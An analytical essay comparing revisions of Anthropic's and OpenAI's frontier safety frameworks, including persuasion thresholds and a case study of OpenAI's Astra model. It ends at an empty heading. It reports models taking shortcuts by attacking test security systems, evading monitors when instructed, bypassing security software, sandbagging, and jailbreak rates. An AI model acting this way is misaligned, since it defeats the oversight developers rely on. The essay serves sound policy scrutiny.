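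Comparing the two versions situation by situation shows only a small gain. A model that can do a junior researcher's whole job could almost certainly pass half of the old autonomy tasks, so version 1.0 would already have required ASL-3 security and deployment measures for it. The new text guarantees only the security, though Anthropic also expects to require protection against theft by states and a strong case about the risk that models pursue goals of their own. In 2023, Anthropic had only sketched such measures as early thoughts on ASL-4. Protection clearly fell for models between the two thresholds, which can do a day's programming but not a junior researcher's job.

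### Narrower coverage

Some of the clearest losses are outright deletions rather than vaguer wording. Version 1.0 called for Anthropic to watch, even at ASL-2, for people who send a model huge numbers of queries in order to copy it, for example by training another model on its answers (distillation). In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the surrounding list of security measures almost word for word but cut this one. According to the changelog, Anthropic cut it because models at ASL-2 have not reached harmful capabilities, so a copy of one would not be dangerous either. That is a good reason if the capability tests are right.

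Dropping cyberattacks from the ASL-3 threshold is a bigger loss, and the changelog does not mention it. In version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic named cyber threats alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Expert testers also had to try to misuse an ASL-3 model for cyberattacks before its release. Version 2.0 keeps a threshold for CBRN weapons but moves cyberattacks to a list of abilities that "may" require stronger safeguards. Anthropic says that the right threshold is not yet clear and that defenders may benefit from the same abilities, and it promises to consult experts and to test models before or after deployment. A model that made catastrophic cyberattacks much easier would therefore trigger further study under version 2.0, instead of requiring ASL-3 safeguards as it would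 have under version 1.0.

The changelog describes another loss as a clarification. Version 1.0 required ASL-3 security to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive. Version 2.0 lists the attackers more carefully and excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. One participant in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post rightly called the new standard more specific about whom Anthropic has to defend against, but the standard is also lower, which is easy to overlook when a developer describes a change as clearer wording.

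Anthropic also dropped a promise to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training. Version 2.0 requires internal procedures and exercises for a pause, and requires Anthropic to prepare people inside the company for the possibility, but it does not cover finances. A company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it harder to carry one out. The changelog does not list this change.

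### Lists of measures replaced by outcomes

Version 1.0 was unusually detailed about models at ASL-3. Anthropic would keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to misuse the model. It would also search its premises for intruders, require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and set traps for attackers on its network.

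Version 2.0 replaces most of these specific measures with general results. Anthropic must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model, and that it can quickly find and fix ways around its safeguards. It will keep logs where "necessary", and in a footnote it declines to set the number of hours for expert testing. Version 2.0 also adds some duties, such as reapproving the safeguards at least once a year and planning independent security tests.

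Anthropic kept many of the old measures as plans outside the policy. On the day it published version 2.0, it posted its plans for ASL-3 on its website and called them "non-binding". They included searches of the premises, approval by several people for access to model weights, and traps with fake weights. Zhu counts moving a commitment out of the framework as a weakening, and here that seems right, because Anthropic could abandon a plan on a web page without revising its policy. Stein-Perlman nevertheless welcomed the page, since a developer that won't commit to particular measures should still publish its plans.

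The rules for a model whose safeguards are not ready are harder to compare, because version 2.0 is more lenient at first but stricter if interim measures fail. Under version 1.0, if Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a released model, it had to stop offering the model to new customers and look for emergencies among existing ones. Version 2.0 allows interim measures, such as blocking some answers, if they give the same level of assurance as ASL-3. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that version 2.0 sets no time limit on these measures. If they are not enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem is security. Version 1.0 mentioned deletion only as something for executives to consider.

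### Whether vaguer wording is weaker

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, argued that the new policy was weaker and vaguer. Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with descriptions of what it wanted to detect and achieve, and promised to prove later that it had succeeded. He saw this as amounting to "trust us to handle it appropriately". A developer that waits until it needs proof to decide what counts as proof can loosen that standard as models improve, and competition gives it a motive to do so. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

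Anthropic's reasons for the change were that fixed tests may miss new risks or raise alarms far below the level that matters, and that a method can go out of date as soon as researchers find a better one. Anthropic has kept this view, and in its current policy it calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

This argument supports changing tests often better than it supports not naming them. Anthropic could publish its current tests and pass marks, with a date, and replace them whenever it finds better ones. Version 2.0 partly does this, since Anthropic will describe, where possible, the results that would show a model to be unsafe at ASL-2. These descriptions, too, belong in separate updates rather than in the policy.

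Stein-Perlman's position lies between the two. He found it reasonable to describe ASL-3 safeguards in general terms, since it is hard to work out in advance which measures will be best. But he wanted the policy to pass what he calls the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. To pass, the policy would have to be sufficient if other companies adopted it. A general standard fails if the people applying it do not care about the result, so the policy depends on the procedure for applying it, which was little more than a decision by two executives. He would have preferred strong outside auditing. The yearly review that Anthropic added is not a substitute for this, because the reviewers check only whether the company followed its main procedures. They can confirm that a Capability Report exists, but not that the model was far below the threshold.

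When a revision replaces a number with a general standard, the test's result is therefore undetermined by default. "Necessary" retention of logs could mean keeping them for no days or for a year, so it is unclear whether the new requirement is stricter or weaker than 30 days. The change on theft by states is a regression, because even a demanding interpretation of the new text requires less than the old text did.

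Version 2.0 gives some support to the stricter approach of counting only the weakest interpretation in the range. A footnote leaves unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, so an outsider cannot insist on a more demanding interpretation. But Anthropic must defend its interpretation in writing to its board and the trust, invite criticism from its staff and publish a summary. The weakest interpretation would be awkward to defend in that process, so a verdict of "undetermined" seems fairer than "fell". SaferAI is right that accountability to outsiders suffered, but it is unclear whether this made Anthropic's models less safe.

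### The verdicts

On the clause-by-clause reading, version 2.0 fails. The longer testing interval alone is enough.

The revision is mixed overall. Anthropic took on the burden of proof and added reports, staff criticism, outside experts, a yearly review and a duty to tell the American government when a model needs more than ASL-2. But it also tests less often, and it removed the triggers for autonomy and cyberattacks. There is no common scale for weighing procedural improvements against a missing threshold. The losses probably weigh more for cyberattacks, because a better procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold does not help where there is no threshold. For biological weapons, the revision may well be a net improvement, since a threshold remains and Anthropic now has to show that its models are below it.

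The revision also fails on the justified reading, though less clearly. Anthropic gave a good reason for dropping the rule on distillation and a fair one for testing less often. Its reason for downgrading the autonomy trigger is weak, and it gave no reason for dropping its promise to keep its finances ready for a pause.

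## A risk category removed: OpenAI and persuasion

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, it stopped treating cyberattacks as a trigger for stronger safeguards but kept them in the policy as something to study. OpenAI went further with persuasion, the risk that a model could change what people believe or do. Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first Preparedness Framework, but version 2, released in April 2025, has no threshold, test or release rule for it.

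### What the 2023 framework required

OpenAI (2023) rated its models on cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The persuasion rating depended on how skilled a human persuader a model could match at almost no cost. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes a skilled person a lot of time, so a model could be dangerous just by making it cheap.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Consequence OpenAI expected |
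|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper | Help for scams, biased journalism and election campaigns |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to move almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of states, extraction of secrets |

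OpenAI could not release a model still rated High after safeguards, or further develop one still rated Critical. It committed to testing models before, during and after training, including versions that had no safeguards and that it had fine-tuned for misuse, and to having independent third parties audit the results. The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

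OpenAI described its four categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A tripwire does not have to cause the catastrophe itself, which matters for the criteria OpenAI adopted later.

### The ratings

GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all scored Medium for persuasion between August 2024 and February 2025. GPT-4o was rated Medium overall only because of its persuasion score, since it scored Low in the other three categories and the overall rating was the highest category score.

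OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the most careful of these tests, with thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance. Researchers compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the Medium risk level. A separate study tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human ones, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was only 0.8%.

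Later tests relied less on human participants. For OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, human raters scored replies by people and by models to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. A reply from o3-mini, o1 or GPT-4o had roughly an 80–90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI would have considered a result well above 95% superhuman. Two other tests were games between models. In one, o3-mini without its safeguards played a con artist and got GPT-4o to pay in 79% of conversations, though it extracted only 9% of the money. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* lists only the two games, so the last persuasion rating before OpenAI removed the category came from tests with no human participants.

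None of these tests could have shown whether a model had reached High. ChangeMyView has 4 million members, so its top 1% would be 40,000 people, hardly any of whom could swing a national election. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, said the company was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how someone personalises, distributes and repeats content over time. It added that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign.

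The ratings did not block any of these releases, since OpenAI could release a model rated Medium. The deep research report at first seemed to link the work on persuasion to OpenAI's decision not to offer the model to outside developers through its API. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that this was a wording error (*Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*).

### The five criteria

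Version 2 of the framework introduced five criteria, partly modelled on Meta's. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all of them:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the capability could lead to thousands of people being killed or gravely injured, or to economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
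- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but it does not assess persuasion against each one. The table below compares the old High and Critical levels with each criterion.

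| Criterion | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, if such a model is possible |
| Measurable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Severe | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Net new | Yes, because of the cost | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Doubtful | Probably |

OpenAI's explanation relies mainly on severity, since it refers to its definition of severe harm in the sentence that rules out persuasion. This is a fair argument for the High level. A stolen election is a grave harm, but it does not by itself kill thousands of people, and the definition does not count damage to democracy. The argument is harder to make for the Critical level, because a model that could get almost anyone to act against their interests could presumably persuade an engineer to shut down a power grid or a soldier to hand over a weapon. A capability needs only one qualifying risk to become a Tracked Category,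 so showing that the High level falls short is not enough to exclude persuasion.

High can meet the "net new" criterion even though country-wide change agents already exist, because the criterion also covers cost and the kind of attacker. In 2021, a lone fraudster could not have hired one for almost nothing.

The best reason for leaving persuasion out is that it is hard to measure. A laboratory cannot stage a national election, and it would be unethical to test for the Critical level by trying to make volunteers harm themselves. However, Google DeepMind has since added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI also created a group of Research Categories for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. If measurement was the obstacle, persuasion belonged in that group, and OpenAI does not explain why it isn't there.

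### Critics and defenders

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had praised the first framework for including persuasion, called its removal "definitely not okay" in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He attributes the exclusion to the fifth criterion and sees the sense in it, since a framework for catastrophes can leave out harms that people can deal with once they begin. But he argues that persuasion may be an exception, because its victims might not want to stop it. A model at the Critical level could also convince its testers that it was not Critical. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI was thinking of mundane, reversible persuasion and assumed it would stay that way.

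*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reports more varied reactions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe described the change without condemning it, saying that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it in its rules on development and use, and that it was still unclear how this would work in politics. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models approached them. The published results do not show this for persuasion, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored in the same range on ChangeMyView, but outsiders can no longer check without further ratings.

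An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn gave the best defence of the removal, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a more ambivalent ability than helping to build a weapon. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI's experience supports the point about testing, because the influence operations it had caught often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single-message test would miss. Monitoring real use may therefore reveal more than laboratory tests.

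This is a good argument for monitoring, but not for dropping the tests. Monitoring starts only after release, which may be soon enough for a propaganda campaign that builds over months, but would be too late for a model at the old Critical level, which OpenAI had promised not even to develop further.

### What persuasion lost in the move

OpenAI now covers persuasion under other policies, including the Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave) and restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates misuse and supports technical standards and state laws for showing where AI content comes from.

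Much of this was already in place for o3-mini. The safeguards OpenAI listed for that model included training it to refuse political persuasion tasks, live monitoring, and targeted investigations of influence operations. The change therefore kept some safeguards that had existed alongside the framework's requirements, but dropped the requirements.

First, OpenAI removed the thresholds, which were its only public statement of how much persuasive power would be too much. Second, OpenAI no longer had to test for persuasion before a release. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under version 2, reports that neither model reached High in the three remaining Tracked Categories, which do not include persuasion. Third, the framework no longer barred the release of a model for being too persuasive. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning restricts its customers, and the Model Spec guides its models'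 behaviour, but neither requires OpenAI to withhold a model.

Moving persuasion to another policy would have been neutral if that policy had set a threshold no higher than the old one, required a test before release, and barred OpenAI from releasing or further developing a model that failed the test. The policy would also have had to be public and at least as hard to change as the framework. OpenAI could have replaced the laboratory tests with, say, a small, closely monitored trial release, as long as a bad result stopped the full release.

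### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 document

In May 2026, OpenAI reintroduced a related category, harmful manipulation, as one of four risks that its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers under Californian and European law. OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. These examples concern public opinion, but the general phrase is broad enough to cover the scams and extraction of secrets that the 2023 text also mentioned.

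The document only partly restores what OpenAI removed. Harmful manipulation has its own heading in the chapter on risk tiers, but OpenAI defines no tiers for it. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI describes three levels of capability, with examples. For manipulation, it says only that its approach is "exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but not yet for manipulation.

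| Persuasion or manipulation | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | Yes | None | Yes |
| Levels of capability | Four | None | None |
| Testing before release | Required | Not required | No specific test |
| Bar on release | Above Medium | None | General rule only |

OpenAI's general rule is that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The rule also covers manipulation, which is a gain over the 2025 text. But OpenAI does not say what level of manipulation risk is acceptable, so the rule's strictness is undetermined. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, but this precaution does not apply to manipulation, which has no threshold.

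The document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in two other respects. Its definition of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths in the 2025 framework. OpenAI must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so it could not drop manipulation again without a public explanation. On balance, OpenAI has restored only a small part of what was lost. The risk has a definition and a legal context again, but a model with the persuasive power of the old High level would still not trigger any specific duty.

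### Other changes in coverage

The first framework also included a process for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks nobody had yet identified. OpenAI promised to run this process continually, and a dedicated team had to look for such risks, argue for new categories and report every month, although leadership could change the schedule. Version 2 instead refers to a "holistic" risk assessment and a review of the categories "periodically" or when OpenAI learns something significant. This weakens the duty to keep searching, and OpenAI's list of changes does not mention it. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI will now respond to an unknown risk only once it is known, which somewhat overstates the contrast, since the old process set no threshold for unknown risks and also worked by adding categories.

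OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from a Tracked Category to a Research Category. OpenAI says that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and scarce material, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. In earlier tests of o3-mini, ten experts held 123 conversations with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High, and reviewers later lowered all eight High ratings. OpenAI cautioned that it could not assess some steps at all without classified information.

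Even Mowshowitz accepts this change, because he considers biological weapons by far the greatest of the four CBRN threats. Still, the 2025 text drops the old bar on release. If a model turns out to help significantly with nuclear weapons, the text proposes heightened safeguards in consultation with the American government. The 2026 document includes nuclear weapons in its definition of CBRN risks, but its middle tier covers only biological and chemical threats.

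OpenAI created five Research Categories in all:

| Research Category | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Model autonomy, formerly tracked |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Model autonomy, formerly tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological | CBRN, formerly tracked |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) | New |
| Undermining safeguards | New, though it includes deception, which OpenAI used to test under persuasion |

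OpenAI promises to study these capabilities, develop ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible. It also lists a "potential response" for each. If a model is sandbagging, for example, OpenAI would work around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This is a useful addition, because a model that hides its abilities could make every other threshold in the framework ineffective. But these capabilities have no High or Critical levels. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should track such risks anyway and rely on judgement until it can measure them, treating a suspected High capability as High.

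### Verdicts on the change in coverage

The removal of persuasion fails the clause-by-clause reading of the non-regression test. For a model at the old Medium level, the main change was the loss of testing and a public rating. At High, the old text prohibited release unless safeguards brought the risk down, and at Critical it prohibited further development on the same terms. The new text requires nothing specific to persuasion at either level.

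Considered alone, removing persuasion also fails on the overall reading, because nothing in the framework offsets the loss. The changes in coverage as a whole are mixed, because OpenAI also gained two research areas that could make all its other tests more reliable, and there is no common scale for weighing them against the lost categories. The losses look larger, since the old categories could stop a release and the new ones mostly commit OpenAI to research.

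On the justified reading, the nuclear change passes because OpenAI gives a specific reason that its test results support. The weaker search for unknown risks fails because OpenAI gives no reason for it. The removal of persuasion also fails. OpenAI's argument supports handling ordinary influence operations through monitoring, and perhaps even dropping the High level, but it does not justify dropping the Critical level.

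## Thresholds rebuilt: OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI also changed the rules for the risks it kept. The 2023 framework had four risk levels, and OpenAI scored each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. Only the score with safeguards had to be Medium or below for a release. The 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, and both describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

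"High" therefore no longer means what it did, and OpenAI now regularly releases models rated High. This alone does not show that the rule became weaker, because the new rating does not take safeguards into account.

### Old and new thresholds

The fairest comparison is between the new levels and the old ratings without safeguards. In the last column, "higher" means less protection.

| Area and level | 2023 text | 2025 text | Threshold |
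|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | People with basic training can "create a CBRN threat" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Similar, but clearer |
| Biology, High | An expert can "develop a novel threat vector" | No equivalent at this level | Higher |
| Biology, Critical | "Anyone" can create a known threat | Counts only as High | Higher |
| Biology, Critical | An expert can develop a "highly dangerous" new threat, or the model can do all the work itself | The same | Same |
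| Cybersecurity, High | "High-value exploits against hardened targets" | "Reasonably hardened targets" or "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Probably lower |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Lower |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | New kinds of attack, given only a general goal | The same | Same |
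| AI research, High | Novel tasks that are "a significant step" towards self-improvement | As useful as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Different measure, probably higher |
| AI research, Critical | "Conduct AI research fully autonomously" | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a fivefold speedup lasting months | Higher |
| Autonomy, Critical | The model can survive and replicate by itself, or escape OpenAI's security | No threshold | Removed |

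Cybersecurity is the area where OpenAI became stricter. The old wording would hardly ever have applied, because perhaps no attacker will ever be able to break "all software projects". The new wording, "many" critical systems, is still a demanding condition, but a model can meet it.

In biology, OpenAI removed an early warning. The 2023 text counted a model as High if it helped an expert create even a weak new threat, because weak new threats are a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. The 2025 text sets no threshold for helping experts until the new threat is highly dangerous. But OpenAI now measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. This prevents a gradual increase in helpfulness in which each model looks harmless because the one before it was nearly as helpful. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new threshold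 doesn't specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them.

For AI research, OpenAI switched from measuring tasks to measuring effects on the whole company. The old High level could apply to a model that completed one kind of important work, such as training a new model to edit code better. The new High level requires a benefit equal to giving every researcher a capable assistant, so a model that is too slow or expensive to provide that benefit could stay below High.

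The new Critical level also comes later than the old one. One way to reach it is to complete a generation of progress in four weeks, compared with about 20 in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. After three months, OpenAI would already have gone through about three generations (13 weeks ÷ 4). OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Under the old text, a model would have reached Critical by finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency on its own, which would probably happen before either.

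### Who judges the safeguards, and how

If a model is High without safeguards and OpenAI protects it very well, OpenAI may release it under both the 2023 and 2025 texts. Under the 2023 text, this is because the safeguards lower its score to Medium, and under the 2025 text, because they sufficiently minimise the risk. If the safeguards are poor, OpenAI may not release the model under either text. The two rules can differ only for safeguards of middling quality, where whether OpenAI may release the model depends on how it assesses them.

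In 2023, OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. It now calls this approach "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agrees. A model that refuses 97 out of 100 dangerous questions scores only 3%, but a user who finds a reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) can obtain the other 97 answers. The 2023 text called for testing the "worst known case", so a careful tester would have included known jailbreaks, but the text did not specify how hard to look for new ones.

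Under the 2025 text, OpenAI first lists the ways in which a release could lead to severe harm. It then chooses safeguards for each, decides how to measure them and sets how effective they must be. The results go into a Safeguards Report, on which the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation. This method is better because it examines the safeguards themselves instead of a test score that refusals can lower. However, OpenAI sets the required effectiveness separately for each release, and it describes the safeguards in the framework's appendix as illustrative. It may also consider what rivals have released.

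Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never states how sure it has to be. Sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right goal for any dangerous ability, so the phrase adds no information about a particular one. When it announced the revision, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for meeting this standard. The requirements are more detailed, but the text doesn't make clear whether they are stricter than a cap at Medium. In biology, for example, the old cap still allowed a model to give experts meaningful help with a known weapon. The new standard could allow or forbid this, depending on how strictly it is interpreted.

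Largely the same people make the judgement under both texts, but the 2025 text provides for less outside scrutiny. Instead of the third-party audits it promised in 2023, OpenAI will now involve outside testers if it decides that a release warrants this and suitable testing is available. This is a regression when the two texts are compared. Stein-Perlman also considers the new wording weaker, but more honest, because in his view OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

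OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is a strange description of Medium, which had been the highest risk level at which a model could be released.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrow set of examples, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. In 2023, OpenAI committed to testing both its base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". For biology, this would mean a version trained to be as helpful as possible to someone making a weapon. In 2025, OpenAI committed to testing a version that rarely refuses requests, equipped with the best available tools. The 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI would do if it planned to release a model's weights.

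Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for dropping this commitment without listing the removal among the changes, though he was glad that it had updated the framework. The changelog supports his complaint, since none of its twelve points mentions the removal. The closest point refers to "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities and to a range of techniques, which sounds like an addition.

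The narrower rule is arguably reasonable, because people who can reach a model only through OpenAI's service can't retrain it however they like, so a test without fine-tuning may be closer to the real threat. Letting customers fine-tune a model counts as a new deployment and can require new tests. OpenAI also applied the rule to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity to see whether the model would reach High. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but the review was narrow because OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

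The argument fails if someone steals the weights, because a thief can fine-tune a model that OpenAI never meant to share. It also leaves out that fine-tuning can reveal when a model is performing below its real ability. Stein-Perlman maintains that OpenAI had already ignored this part of the old framework. OpenAI did report using custom fine-tuning in its tests of GPT-4o, so it had not ignored this part entirely, but it is unclear how closely those tests matched the commitment.

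### Testing intervals and internal use

The 2023 text required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, so training a model with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor would have required about four rounds of tests (2⁴ = 16). Under the 2025 text, OpenAI has to test the finished model before release. It tests an earlier version only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. The changelog does not mention that the doubling rule was removed. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that reasoning models can gain new abilities without as much extra training. That would be a good reason to keep the doubling rule and add another trigger.

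However, the new framework covers more kinds of system. It applies to agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that are a substantial advance, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. It also applies when OpenAI changes the conditions of an existing release so much that the earlier reports no longer fit.

Stein-Perlman counts the 2025 rules on misalignment as a gain. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend, and it can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. The 2023 text had one sentence on this, which applied only at the Critical level and required "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin a task of Critical risk unless explicitly told to. The 2025 text requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

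He qualifies his praise. Only cybersecurity clearly triggers the duty, and OpenAI can fulfil it by establishing at least one of five claims, for example that the model shares human values or that monitors would catch it misbehaving. Some of the suggested evidence comes from observing the model's behaviour in tests, which would not expose a model that misbehaves very rarely and happens not to do so during the tests.

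### Astra under both texts

Two days after OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At several points, the framework's old text would have led to different results on the same facts.

| Question about Astra | 2023 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Is it Critical for cybersecurity? | At least High, possibly Critical | Yes |
| May development continue? | Yes, if safeguards lower the risk to High | Yes, once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard and the safeguards are sufficient |
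| Does OpenAI need evidence of alignment? | Yes, if Astra is Critical | Not necessarily |
| Does internal use require safeguards against misalignment? | Nothing specific below Critical | Yes |
| May OpenAI release the ordinary version? | Probably | Yes, if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
| May vetted defenders get a less restricted version? | No clear answer | Yes, on the same condition |
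| Does OpenAI have to rate replication and escape? | Yes | No |

The rating depends on the difference between "all" and "many". In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and common research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws and run its own code outside the browser's sandbox. That version lacked some of the usual defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Astra's results were more modest in tests by the security company Irregular, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

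This evidence makes "many hardened real-world critical systems" a defensible, fairly cautious conclusion, but it falls far short of supporting "all software projects". Under the 2023 text, Astra could therefore have been rated Critical only through the other condition, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack given a general goal. OpenAI repeats that condition but does not state whether Astra met it. The new wording thus made a Critical rating more likely. In 2025, Stein-Perlman thought even the new threshold sounded extremely high, and Astra reached it in less than a year and a half.

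The 2025 text is less clear about what should happen to a Critical model during development. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix describes the High standard, but the framework has no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the new version in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

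When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating in August, it paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Whether this satisfied the clause depends on how "specified" is read. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the standard when it drew up the new controls, because the clause does not require publication. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written down a complete Critical standard. The 2023 rule was more flexible about development, since it let OpenAI continue if safeguards brought the risk down to High and OpenAI could "reasonably assure" itself that continuing was safe.

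The old text may have been stricter about alignment. OpenAI ran difficult hacking tests in which a model could take a shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and it found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. These results probably fall short of "dependable evidence". Under the 2025 text, OpenAI could rely on monitoring and containment instead, although it also worked on alignment.

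OpenAI's results suggest that the ordinary version would have qualified for release under the 2023 text. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of an attack. Jailbreaks make this less certain. The model refused 91.5% of a set of hostile prompts designed to get around its training, so someone trying ten of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

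1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%,

if the attempts were independent and there were no other protection. OpenAI does have other protection, including classifiers that block answers. When it combined previously reported jailbreaks with a standard test of exploit-writing, none led to a qualifying exploit. A search for new jailbreaks did find some that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then took measures against them.

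The version for vetted defenders is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would first offer the strongest functions to a small group of testers. Under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for defenders, Astra completed 92% of the same proof-of-concept requests. If OpenAI repeated its capability tests on this version, as the 2023 text prescribed, the score would probably be at least High and would rule out a release. Yet the 2023 text also listed "restricting deployment to trusted parties" as a potentially effective safeguard, and a capability test cannot measure who is using the model. The 2025 text resolves this problem by accepting trusted access as one way to control misuse.

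The largest uncertainty lies outside cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, although it solved 78% of 41 real problems that had come up in internal experiments and taken researchers hours or days to fix. A model this good at debugging might well have met the old description of High, but fixing bugs differs from completing open-ended research tasks. The 2023 text also required a rating for the ability to replicate or to escape OpenAI's security. In one internal test, Astra got past 10 of 22 pieces of software inspired by those in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says it has further layers of defence behind such software, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have escaped. If the old tests had produced a High rating that safeguards could not lower, OpenAI would have had to withhold the model, whatever its cybersecurity score.

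The system card acknowledges that further fine-tuning might reveal abilities that the tests missed. Such abilities could raise a rating in biology or AI research, but not in cybersecurity, where the rating is already at the top of the scale.

### Verdicts on the rebuilt thresholds

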